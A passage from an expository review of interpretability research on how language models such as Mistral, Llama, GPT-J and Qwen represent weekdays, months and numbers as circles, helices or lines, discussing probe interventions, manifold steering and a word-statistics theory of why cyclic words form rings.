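Here α is the number of the day, with Monday as 0. For months, 12 replaces the 7. The reduction to five components matters because Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions. With that many dimensions and only 49 prompts, a probe could map almost any set of activations onto a perfect circle.

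To change the day to α′, they replaced the activation with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts. The bracket is the step in the plane from the average's position to that of the new day. P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, finds the smallest change in the five coordinates that produces this step, and Wᵀ turns that change back into a full-length vector. If one applies the probe to x*, it gives exactly circle(α′).

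The formula does not include the original activation x, so at this token and layer the model receives the same average vector for every prompt, except for the two numbers that give the new position on the circle.

For example, to change the starting day from Monday to Thursday in the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the researchers replace the activation on "Monday" with the average activation, shifted so that the probe's output moves from Monday's position on the circle, (1, 0), to Thursday's, (−0.90, 0.43), three sevenths of a turn further on. They leave the token "Two" unchanged and let the remaining layers run. A model that takes the starting day from the circle should now favour Saturday over Wednesday. This is a reasonable expectation for Mistral, which answers Saturday when the prompt actually names Thursday. Llama answers Tuesday to that prompt, so even a perfect intervention would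 not make Saturday its top choice.

The measure of success is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, here Wednesday minus Saturday. It is positive if Wednesday still has the higher logit and negative if Saturday does, so a more negative value means a more effective intervention. Changing each of the 49 weekday prompts to each of the six other days gives 294 measurements per layer, and the months give 1,584.

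If an intervention only erased the starting day, the average logit difference would be exactly zero. The logits would depend only on the duration, and the differences would cancel because the measurements include every pair of days in both orders. An average clearly below zero therefore means that the intervention replaced the old day with the new one.

Engels and colleagues compared the circle with three other interventions on the same token. The first replaced the whole activation with the one from a prompt that contained the new day. This is the upper limit, since it includes any mistakes the model makes on that prompt. The second replaced only the five principal components. The third replaced the whole activation with the average, which erases the day.

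In the early layers of both models, on both tasks, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. The researchers considered the evidence especially good for the weekdays. The effect dropped at around layers 15 to 17. Their other experiments indicated that the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt in these layers, after which it is too late to alter the answer by changing the original token. Haim and McNamee found a similar limit in the later models, where changes to the starting day or month worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers.

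### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

Intervening on the circle usually worked better than replacing the five principal components, even though the circle's plane lies within the space they span. This can happen because replacing the five components leaves any other trace of "Monday" in the activation, where later layers can still use it, whereas the circle intervention averages such traces away.

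The experiment therefore tests whether a position on the circle is sufficient for the model to answer. When every other clue to the starting day is removed from that token, the model still answers about as well as it does with the complete activation.

To test whether the model needs the circle, one would have to do the opposite experiment, averaging out only the plane of the circle, keeping everything else, and checking whether the model can still do the sum. The weaker result for the five components suggests that it sometimes could, because something outside them seems to have kept shifting the answer back towards the original day. In normal use, a model might take the day from several places at once, or mainly from somewhere else, and depend on the circle alone only when an experimenter has removed the alternatives. Also, no prompt produces the average vector, so a model may process it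 differently from an ordinary activation.

Sufficiency also does not require the model to treat the days as a circle. The intervention only ever wrote one of seven familiar positions, so a model that had learned a separate response to each position would pass the test equally well, without using the fact that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

### Moving through the rest of the plane

To see how the model treats other positions in the plane, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at layer 5 of Mistral to points at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, and recorded which day had the highest logit at each point. They did this for durations of two, three, four and five days.

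If the model used only one of the plane's two coordinates, the regions for the seven answers would be parallel stripes. If it used distance from the centre, they would be concentric bands, and if it used the angle, they would be wedges that meet in the middle. The researchers found that the angle encodes the day. This is their best evidence that the model needs both coordinates, because no single coordinate determines an angle.

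However, a model that reads seven separate directions could also produce wedges. Suppose a later layer takes the inner product of the activation with seven vectors spaced around the ring, one per day, and the largest result determines the day. Doubling the activation's distance from the centre doubles all seven results, so the day stays the same and the regions are again wedges. The sweep therefore supports a two-dimensional code for the day but does not show that the model rotates anything.

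A map that records only the model's top answer also doesn't show whether the output changes smoothly from one day to the next or switches suddenly halfway. Gupta and colleagues later measured this change directly in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the output on weekday sums moved in steps, as it had on their ordinary sentences.

### Using the plane that clustering found

In the experiments so far, Engels and colleagues had located the circle with calendar prompts, so the results provide little evidence about the clusters of sparse autoencoder latents. The model might have used one circle for sums and another in ordinary text. To check, they repeated the intervention in the plane of Mistral's weekday cluster, which they had found without any calendar sums.

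The researchers had clustering results for Mistral only at layer 8. They projected that layer's activations for the weekday sums onto the cluster's plane and fitted a probe there as before. The plane came from the clustering, but they still used the day names to learn which position belonged to which day. They then tried the probe at layers 6 to 10, assuming that neighbouring layers represent the days similarly. For comparison, they also moved the ordinary circular probe from layer 8 to the other layers.

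| Probe, fitted at layer 8 | Average logit difference at layer 8 | At layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| In the five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| In the plane of the cluster | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference between two logits corresponds to a ratio between two probabilities, so at −2.58 the new answer is typically about 13 times as likely as the original one, and at −2.01 about 7.5 times. The loss is noticeable, though Engels and colleagues call it slight, and the intervention clearly also works in the plane from the cluster. Mistral can therefore use, for weekday sums, the ring that was found in a search of general text.

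The results at layer 6 are more surprising. The ordinary probe's 0.029 is almost exactly what erasing the day would give, so the model could not use the probe's edit as a day. But the plane from the cluster worked at least as well at layer 6 as at layer 8.

One possible reason is the data used to find each plane. The ordinary probe could use any mixture of the five components that produced a good circle on 49 nearly identical prompts, including details peculiar to layer 8. The autoencoder learned its decoder vectors from far more text, and more varied text, where such details would have been less useful. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may find features that are "more 'true' (or at least more robust)". The results support "more robust", for one task in one model and over a few neighbouring layers. They don't show that the model itself treats the plane as a unit, since a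 direction can work well at several layers and still be only part of what the model uses.

### Where the answer comes from

The interventions concern the starting day. To find where the model combines it with the duration, Engels and colleagues took 40 pairs of problems that differed in the starting day or the duration. In each pair, they copied the output of the MLP or the attention heads at one layer and token from one run into the other and measured how much the answer changed. The results suggested that MLPs first process the tokens for the day and the duration, then a small number of attention heads copy the results to the last token, "is", where further MLPs produce the answer.

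This locates the calculation but doesn't show what form the answer takes. The leading principal components at the last token show no obvious circle of answers, so the researchers developed a method called explanation via regression. They use linear regression to predict the activations from simple, chosen functions of the prompt, then look at what the prediction misses. The share of the variation that the functions explain is r².

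The weekday analysis began with 14 functions, one for each starting day and one for each duration, each equal to 1 if the prompt contains that item and 0 otherwise. If the last token represented the day and the duration only separately, these functions would explain its whole representation. Anything they leave unexplained depends on the combination of day and duration, as the answer does.

At layer 25 of Mistral, the two leading principal components of this remainder showed the seven answers in a very clear circle. The researchers then added two more functions to the regression, the cosine and sine of the answer's angle. Engels and colleagues give the following values of r² for Mistral:

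| Layer | Inputs only | Inputs and the answer's circle |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 91.4% | 94.4% |
| 23 | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| 25 | 81.9% | 91.2% |
| 27 | 74.8% | 87.7% |
| 29 | 70.4% | 84.6% |

In later layers, the inputs explain less and less, and the circle of answers explains more. At layer 25, the circle's two functions account for just over half of what the first 14 functions leave unexplained.

The regression also picked up a fainter circle for the difference between the starting day and the duration, which adds 2.5 percentage points at layer 25. This may be a clue to the method. A network can add two angles by multiplying their cosines and sines, but a single product gives the difference along with the sum:

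cos a · cos b = ½cos(a + b) + ½cos(a − b)

A network that did not fully cancel the second term would leave this kind of trace. But the difference also gives the day two days before Monday, so the model may simply represent both possible readings of "from".

Engels and colleagues suggested, based on the circle of answers, that the late MLP layers may use a trigonometric method such as the "clock" algorithm. The evidence is indirect because they did not intervene on the answer's circle, so they did not establish that later layers use it. The circle could also be a result of the calculation rather than part of it. If a model tends to represent days on a circle, an answer that is a day will end up there however the model worked it out.

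Their evidence that MLPs combine the inputs and attention heads only copy them is also incomplete. They applied the regression to the outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects in each model and task, and reported that before layer 25, adding the answer to the inputs explained almost no additional variance. This is true of most of these heads, but in the results for months, adding the answer raises r² for one head in layer 19 from 0.40 to 0.66, so some heads may already carry part of the answer at that stage.

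Llama represents the answer to the Months task with more than a single circle. At layer 25, the regression also needed a function for whether the answer is an odd- or even-numbered month, and a second circle that repeats every six months. With these and both inputs included, r² was still only 76.2%. It rose to 90.7% when the researchers added a separate function for each value of the starting month plus the duration, apparently before subtracting 12 from sums that run past December. A model that only rotated a point around a circle of months would not need the sum before subtraction. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later found that Llama-3.1-8B first computes an ordinary sum in base 10, then converts it to a day or month.

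## Later tests of when models use curved representations

A model can represent the days of the week on a circle without rotating that circle to add days. This seems to be true of Llama-3.1-8B, which Feucht and colleagues studied. It instead adds using circular representations of ordinary numbers, which researchers first described in work on plain addition.

### Adding numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They focused on GPT-J, which has simpler MLPs than Llama and answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums correctly.

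They first looked for repetition in GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, using a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose in a roughly straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation of a number a:

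h(a) = C·B(a), where B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The researchers fitted the matrix C by linear regression. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, the shape of a spring. The researchers call their shape, which has four circles sharing one line, a generalised helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, so it reflects their expectations more than the other three periods do.

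On each circle, a number's angle gives its remainder after division by the period. To add 6 and 8 on the circle of period 10, a model would add 216 degrees to 288 degrees. The total of 504 degrees is one full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. On the circle of period 100, the same sum comes to 50.4 degrees, the position of 14. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so circles with shorter periods help tell them apart.

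To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for the first number in a prompt with the activation that the helix formula gives for another number. They then measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. For comparison, they substituted the other number's actual activation, either whole or reduced to its nine leading principal components, as many as the formula has terms. The table gives the rise at the best layer for six tasks.

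| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

With the same model and numbers, the helix does better than the principal components on addition, subtraction and remainders. It does worse on the other three tasks, so GPT-J must be using something about the numbers in those tasks that the helix leaves out.

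Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran the opposite experiment, which the 2024 work on weekdays did not include. When they removed the helix's dimensions and kept everything else, performance on addition fell about as much as when they removed the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula does not fit just any data.

They propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the "clock" algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs read the answer from it. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b reproduced the last token's effect on the answer better than 27 principal components did. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. They suspect that it uses the identity

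cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

which requires the model to multiply something about a by something about b. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's MLPs work differently.

### Days and months as ordinary numbers

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months and the 24-hour clock, along with plain sums. For durations of up to one full cycle, it answered 92% of the weekday questions, 82% of the month questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly. Most of its mistakes came when the count passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December".

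They located the calculation with distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace of the model's activations. The subspace is trained so that copying the part of an activation inside it from one prompt to another changes the answer as predicted. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of copies that give the predicted answer.

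Just before the MLP of layer 18, interventions at the last token could change the starting item or the duration separately with an accuracy above 95%. Just after that MLP, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and interventions could change the answer almost perfectly. This shift happened at the same layer in all three calendar tasks and in plain addition. Yet a circular probe could not reliably find a ring of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. If Llama had computed the answer by rotating the weekday ring, that ring should have been present at layer 18.

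To find out what was there instead, Feucht and colleagues copied answers between tasks. When they copied the answer to "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama named February, the 14th month counting from January. This worked about as often as Llama answers ordinary month questions correctly. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer 14. More than 60% of the copies from months gave the predicted number, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and none made the model name a month.

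A ring of twelve months cannot explain these numbers, because 3 and 15 are the same point on it and Llama distinguished such pairs. Llama had often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong. Copies from month questions it had failed, such as twenty months after October, produced the correct total 63% of the time. In these cases, the mistake must have come later, when Llama converted the total (30 in this example) to a month.

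Most of the computation at layer 18 depends on 28 of the MLP's neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Calculations with months rely on 16 of the 28 neurons, and those with weekdays rely on 15. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's combined output points to the sum's position on the circle with that period.

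In Llama's MLPs, each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. For calendar questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting item and the other on the duration. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this kind of product in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues suggest that it combines the two inputs, but they did not show that the neurons compute the cosine identity exactly. For plain sums, however, both readings respond to both numbers.

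Engels and colleagues were partly right to suggest that late layers use a trigonometric method. Llama appears to add angles, but on circles suited to base 10 rather than circles with a period of 7 or 12. This may explain why Engels and colleagues' regression for the months in Llama 3 8B needed a term for odd and even answers. The regression's other extra term, a circle with a period of six months, has no obvious counterpart among the periods that Feucht and colleagues found.

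The 2024 interventions on the starting day are compatible with this account. A position on the weekday ring identifies the day, which the model can then treat as a number. However, Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and only questions that count forwards. Mistral 7B, which made different mistakes in the 2024 tests, might still add in another way. The researchers also had to enlarge the radius of the circles found in plain sums tenfold to steer calendar answers with them, which suggests that other parts of the activation also encode some of the sum.

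### Moving the answer along a curve

The ring of answers forms too late to be used in the addition, but it could still control which day the model outputs. Engels and colleagues found such a ring in Mistral but did not intervene on it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) intervened at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, after the ring has formed.

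They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points, one per day. After reducing the activations to 64 principal components, they drew a smooth closed curve through the points in calendar order. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer, treating all words other than the seven days as a single eighth option.

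To compare two sets of probabilities, p and q, they used the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = (1/√2)·‖√p − √q‖

The distance between two sets of probabilities is the ordinary distance between their square roots, divided by √2. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Taking square roots gives more weight to changes in small probabilities, so an increase from 0% to 1% counts about 14 times as much as an increase from 50% to 51%.

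This weighting makes a ring visible in the outputs. Llama gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to that day's neighbours. If each answer got 90% and the days on either side got 5% each, the distance between the outputs for Monday and Tuesday would be 0.76, for Monday and Wednesday 0.97, and for Monday and Thursday 1. If every answer got 100%, all the distances would be 1 and there would be no ring.

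Wurgaft and colleagues report that the two curves are approximately isometric, meaning distances along one are roughly proportional to distances along the other. For weekdays, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.99, but it fell to 0.89 when they measured the distances between activations in a straight line instead. They repeated the analysis with months, and with letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which form open curves instead of rings.

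| Task | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-isometry is weaker evidence than these correlations suggest. Both curves go through the days in an order that the researchers supplied, so distance along either curve mostly counts the days in between, and any two such curves will agree if their steps are roughly even. Seven perpendicular vectors of equal length would pass the same test, though they don't form a flat ring. The straight-line correlation is more informative. For seven points spaced evenly on a flat ring, straight-line distances would have a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between points, so the measured 0.89 suggests that the days at layer 28 lie on something more bent or less even.

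In the main experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with points along paths from one day to another, using 50 points per path. They call this manifold steering when the path follows the curve. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire, the company where much of the team is based, reports in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that the most likely words in the middle of some straight paths were not days.

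The researchers measured how far the output strayed from the curve of normal outputs, totaled over each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curved path and 0.93 along the straight one. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. Over the four tasks, the output strayed about 2.8 times as far along the straight path.

However, the curve was constructed to pass through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model would be expected to name those days there. A path made of straight segments from each day to the next would pass through the same points. The result is good evidence for visiting the days in order, but weaker evidence that the curve between them matters. Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary text produces few activations in the gaps between the days in this same model.

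A test in the opposite direction partly answers this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce it, without giving the optimiser any information about the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For months, the figures were 0.75 and 0.32. These matches are far from perfect, and for ages the R² was only 0.47.

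Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, object that the method works only if someone labels the activations and decides beforehand whether the concept forms a ring or an open curve. They instead train a small network to map activations so that the distances between them match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. This requires a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but no label for each prompt. On the same four tasks, its outputs strayed less than the baselines' on weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but more on letters and ages. It had an advantage because it was trained with a measure closely related to the one used to score it. Even so, if another path can keep the outputs more natural than the fitted ring does, the ring is a useful guide for steering weekdays but not the only right one.

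Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that in all these tasks the concept they steered was also the model's answer, and that they did not change any intermediate step of a calculation. Their experiments show that the late ring can control which day the model names, but not whether the model computes with a curve earlier, while it is still working out the answer.

### Comparing numbers along a line

A position along a line is enough to tell which of two numbers is larger. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied this task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. Their title refers to a study of line-breaking in which a model does compute with a curve. They gave Qwen one worked example and then a sentence to complete, such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

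The activations for the first number form a visible curve at layer 13. But the researchers could control the comparison with single directions, and they describe the calculation as follows:

1. At layer 13, the activation on the first number includes the number's size as a position along one direction, u.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies this size to the second number's token, where it lies along another direction, v₁. The second number's own size is already there, along v₂.
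3. Some neurons in the MLP of layer 14 make local comparisons, each within a limited range of numbers. Others detect which range the numbers are in.
4. Neurons in the MLP of layer 15 combine these into a comparison that works over the full range, and write the result along a single direction.
5. Later layers use this result to produce the first or the second number.

After step 2, the activation contains the sum

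v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that increase with them. The two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08. This makes a plane, but one that divides cleanly into two one-dimensional features, much like latitude and longitude. The researchers traced the comparison to twelve neurons, six in each of the two MLPs.

In one example of the intervention test, the model first reads 99 and 61. It then reads 12 and 61, and the researchers copy part of the first run into the second. If the copied part encodes that the first number is larger, the model should now answer 12 rather than 99, because at this stage it computes which number is larger and gets that number's digits separately. The table gives the share of 400 such tests in which the model produced exactly the predicted number. The two runs differed in the first number for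 the first column and in the second number for the second column.

| Part copied | First number differed | Second number differed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction u on the first number, layer 13 | 0.94 | – |
| Whole activation on the first number, layer 13 | 0.003 | – |
| Direction v₂ on the second number, layer 13 | 0 | 0.785 |
| Whole activation on the second number, layer 13 | 0 | 0.115 |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
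| Direction for the result, layer 15 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Copying a single direction often works better than copying the whole activation. For the second number, this is because copying the whole activation also copies the number's last digit. In one test, copying the activation for 89 onto the number 52 made the model answer 59. The comparison changed as predicted, but the answer took its last digit from 89. If only the first digit is counted, copying the whole activation scores 0.98. Copying only the direction v₂ changes the number's apparent size without changing its digits.

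Copying the first number's whole activation gave the right first digit in only 7% of tests, although this moves the activation along u by the same amount as copying u alone. Something else in the activation must counteract the change along u. The score of 0.94 therefore shows the effect of changing u while everything else stays the same, which may be larger than u's contribution when the model reads a number normally.

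Hindupur and colleagues likewise claim only that these directions are sufficient, not necessary. They found u with distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction that changes the answer most reliably, so it can find a shortcut that the model does not normally use. A second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction (cosine 0.99), and the neurons and the attention head were consistent with the same explanation. With three numbers, the model appeared to use the same method, marking at each new number whether it was the largest so far.

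### Two jobs for one curve

If a line is enough for comparing numbers, the rest of the curve may serve another purpose. The digits that came along in Qwen suggest that it helps the model recall which number is represented. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) examines this idea in a network small enough to analyse mathematically. The network takes a sequence of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and outputs the largest so far at every step. Each number i has a learned vector Eᵢ. A single attention layer gives more weight to earlier numbers whose vectors have a larger inner product with the current number's vector. A second set of learned vectors, Uⱼ, converts the result into an answer.

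To do the task reliably, the network has to meet two conditions. For a current number q, the largest number m must beat every smaller number k in the competition for attention, and the network must then recognise m:

E_q·E_m > E_q·E_k

E_m·U_m > E_m·Uⱼ for every other j

The first condition favours a straight line. The current number is also compared with itself, so a larger number's vector must be longer than a smaller one's. For given winning margins, the arrangement with the smallest total squared length puts all the vectors on one ray from the origin, in order of length. But this arrangement cannot meet the second condition. Lengthening a vector along a ray multiplies all its inner products with the Uⱼ by the same factor, so the same j gives the largest inner product for every number.

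The vectors therefore need something outside the ray, but it doesn't have to be a curve. Hindupur, Fel and Ba give a straight-line solution. If Eᵢ = (aᵢ, 1) and Uⱼ = (2aⱼ, −aⱼ²), where the aᵢ increase with i, then

Eᵢ·Uⱼ = aᵢ² − (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

which is largest when j = i. Nothing in the task forces the network to bend its representation of numbers.

The trained network gave the right answer at more than 99.9% of positions, and its number vectors still formed a long curve. The first principal component explained about 70% of their variation and rose almost steadily with the number, while the rest of each vector traced a winding path. The first component, which Hindupur, Fel and Ba call the order component, accounted for nearly all the differences in attention. The rest, which they call the readout component, accounted for recognising the number.

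They tested the division by swapping in one component at a time from a larger number. Suppose a component of 300 is replaced with that of 700, and a 500 appears later. If only the order component is replaced, the network should keep outputting 300 after the 500, because it ranks the token as 700 but still reads it out as 300. If only the readout component is replaced, it should output 700 at first and then switch to 500.

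Replacing the order component changed the ranking at 40% of the relevant positions but changed the reported identity at under 1%. Replacing the readout component changed the identity at 92% and the ranking at under 3%. The 40% figure is low mainly because attention does not settle firmly on one number when two are close. In a second experiment, the researchers gave a small number the order component of the real maximum, and the network reported the small number 87% of the time. Replacing other directions had neither effect, but those changes were also much smaller, so they are a weak control.

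A linear probe predicted the numbers from the vectors with an R² of 0.98, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the order component. A researcher who relied on the probe would therefore have mostly missed the direction that the network uses to compare numbers.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba contrast two views of such curves. The "crystal-like" view is that a curve is a single object whose shape an intervention must preserve. They favour the "clay-like" view, in which a curve can be separated into parts with different functions. Their experiments support this second view for this network, but they do not claim that large models divide their curves in the same way. The order component also depends on the design of the attention layer, since it disappeared when they trained a variant whose attention was based on distances instead of inner products.

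### What remains of the one-dimensional picture

The comparison results partly support the one-dimensional picture. A given calculation may use only a single direction even when a plot of the activations shows a curve. Someone who knew about u, v₁ and v₂ could predict much of Qwen's behaviour on this task without knowing that the numbers lie on a curve. In Prieto and colleagues' terms, these directions are value-coding, like latitude, so they fit the one-dimensional picture better than Olah's definition of linearity.

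A model that adds numbers on a circle of period 10 needs both of the circle's coordinates. For this reason, and because experiments connect the number circles to particular neurons and to the calculation itself, they are stronger evidence for multidimensional features than the weekday ring. The period of 2 is an exception because its sine is zero for every whole number, so the "circle" is only a line with odd numbers at one end and even numbers at the other.

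These findings are also a problem for the statistical definition of a feature that Engels and colleagues used in their search. A number's position on the line determines its position on every circle, so the parts of the helix are far from independent, and by that definition they appear to be a single feature. Their alternative definition, based on interventions, works better here because it allows the number of dimensions to depend on the task. However, the evidence for the two uses comes from different language models, since addition was tested in GPT-J and Llama and comparison in Qwen. The small attention network is the clearest case of one curve being used in two ways.

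Unlike the number helix, the weekday ring cannot be reduced to a line, because a flat ring has no direction along which all the days lie in order. Along any straight line across it, the days' positions rise for part of the week and fall for the rest. To decide whether Tuesday comes before Friday in a week that starts on Monday, a model would need both coordinates of the ring or information from outside it, such as the days' numbers.

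## Why cyclic words end up on a circle

A model may place the days on a circle because of how people write about them, whether or not it ever does addition with them. According to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, months close together in the year tend to appear in similar contexts, and a model that learns this regularity arranges them in a cycle. Deriving a circle from these similarities takes only a little trigonometry.

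### From a table of similarities to a circle

Suppose the similarity between two days, meaning how alike their contexts are, depends only on how far apart the days are in the week. Monday is then as similar to Tuesday as Saturday is to Sunday. No two days in a repeating week are more than three days apart, so we need only four numbers, c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₃, for the similarities at distances 0 to 3. The 7 × 7 table of similarities is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front.

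The main patterns in the table are its eigenvectors. These are lists of seven numbers that keep their shape when multiplied by the table and only grow or shrink by a constant factor, the eigenvalue. In a circulant table they are waves. Number the days j from 0 to 6 and take the wave cos(2πkj/7), which completes k cycles in a week. Multiplication by the table turns the value for day j into a weighted sum over all seven days. The two days at distance d from day j contribute

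c_d·[cos(2πk(j + d)/7) + cos(2πk(j − d)/7)] = 2c_d·cos(2πkd/7)·cos(2πkj/7)

This is a multiple of the value that day j started with, and the multiple is the same for every day. The whole wave therefore keeps its shape and grows or shrinks by the factor

λₖ = c₀ + 2c₁·cos(2πk/7) + 2c₂·cos(4πk/7) + 2c₃·cos(6πk/7)

The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so the patterns come in pairs except at k = 0, where the cosine is constant and the sine is zero. The following illustrative values use invented similarities of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 at distances 0 to 3.

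| Cycles per week (k) | Eigenvalue | Patterns | Arrangement of the days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 1 | All in the same place |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 | Circle in calendar order |
| 2 | 0.44 | 2 | Circle with two sevenths of a turn per day |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2 | Circle with three sevenths of a turn per day |

If a model gives the days vectors whose inner products match the table, the eigenvectors supply their coordinates, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. For k = 1, day j lies at

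√(2λ₁/7)·(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

This is a circle of radius 0.60 with the days in order. The part that all days share has length 0.68, so the two parts together give a cone like the one in GPT-2. After PCA subtracts the average of the seven vectors, the calendar circle accounts for 66% of the remaining variation and the k = 2 circle for another 23%.

The calendar order depends on similarity falling as days get further apart. If days two apart were the most alike, with similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 at distances of 1, 2 and 3 days, the largest circle would be the one for k = 3, which would run Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday. The statistics of text can therefore explain the order of the days, which the need for cyclic addition could not.

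### The ring in simple word embeddings

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theory of word embeddings. Word embedding models, such as word2vec, are older and simpler models that learn one fixed vector for each word, based on which words occur near it. They have no layers or attention, and they do no arithmetic.

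Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues measure similarity by

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Mᵢⱼ is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Some of the same researchers had shown earlier that word2vec approximately learns the largest eigenvectors of this table. The circulant argument therefore applies almost directly if, for words on a common scale such as the months, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the two words. The researchers call this assumption translation symmetry.

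They checked the assumption on English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text and counting pairs up to 16 words apart. The table for the months was close to circulant, and similarity fell roughly exponentially with distance. For many evenly spaced words and this kind of decline, they proved that the radius of the circle with k cycles is proportional to

1/√(1 + σ²π²k²)

where σ measures how slowly similarity fades. The circle with one cycle is always the largest, which is why a plot of the first two components shows the months in order.

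The word embeddings contained a ring of months, except for "May", which is also a verb. The researchers left "May" out when they computed the principal components. They found the same ring in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When they gave Gemma only the name of a month, "May" was out of place at every layer. When the month followed the words "The month of the year is", the distortion faded through the layers. This suggests that word statistics determine a word's initial position, which the model then corrects using context.

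Karkada and colleagues next removed the statistics that seemed to produce the ring. They set the similarity between every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a ring in the correct order.

Their explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

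P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year gives any two seasonal words a similarity that depends only on the time between their peaks, so the table for all seasonal words is circulant. Its largest eigenvalues grow with the number of such words, and changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects them. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

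This also probably explains why "winter" lay between December and January in Mistral's ring. If so, the months and seasons get their positions from the same source, and the ring represents the time of year more than it represents a list of twelve names.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative. The theory still predicts the relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not their absolute sizes. For Gemma, the evidence is that the shapes match. The researchers altered the statistics behind word embeddings, but not the text that a language model learned from.

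### Bent rings and the circle of years

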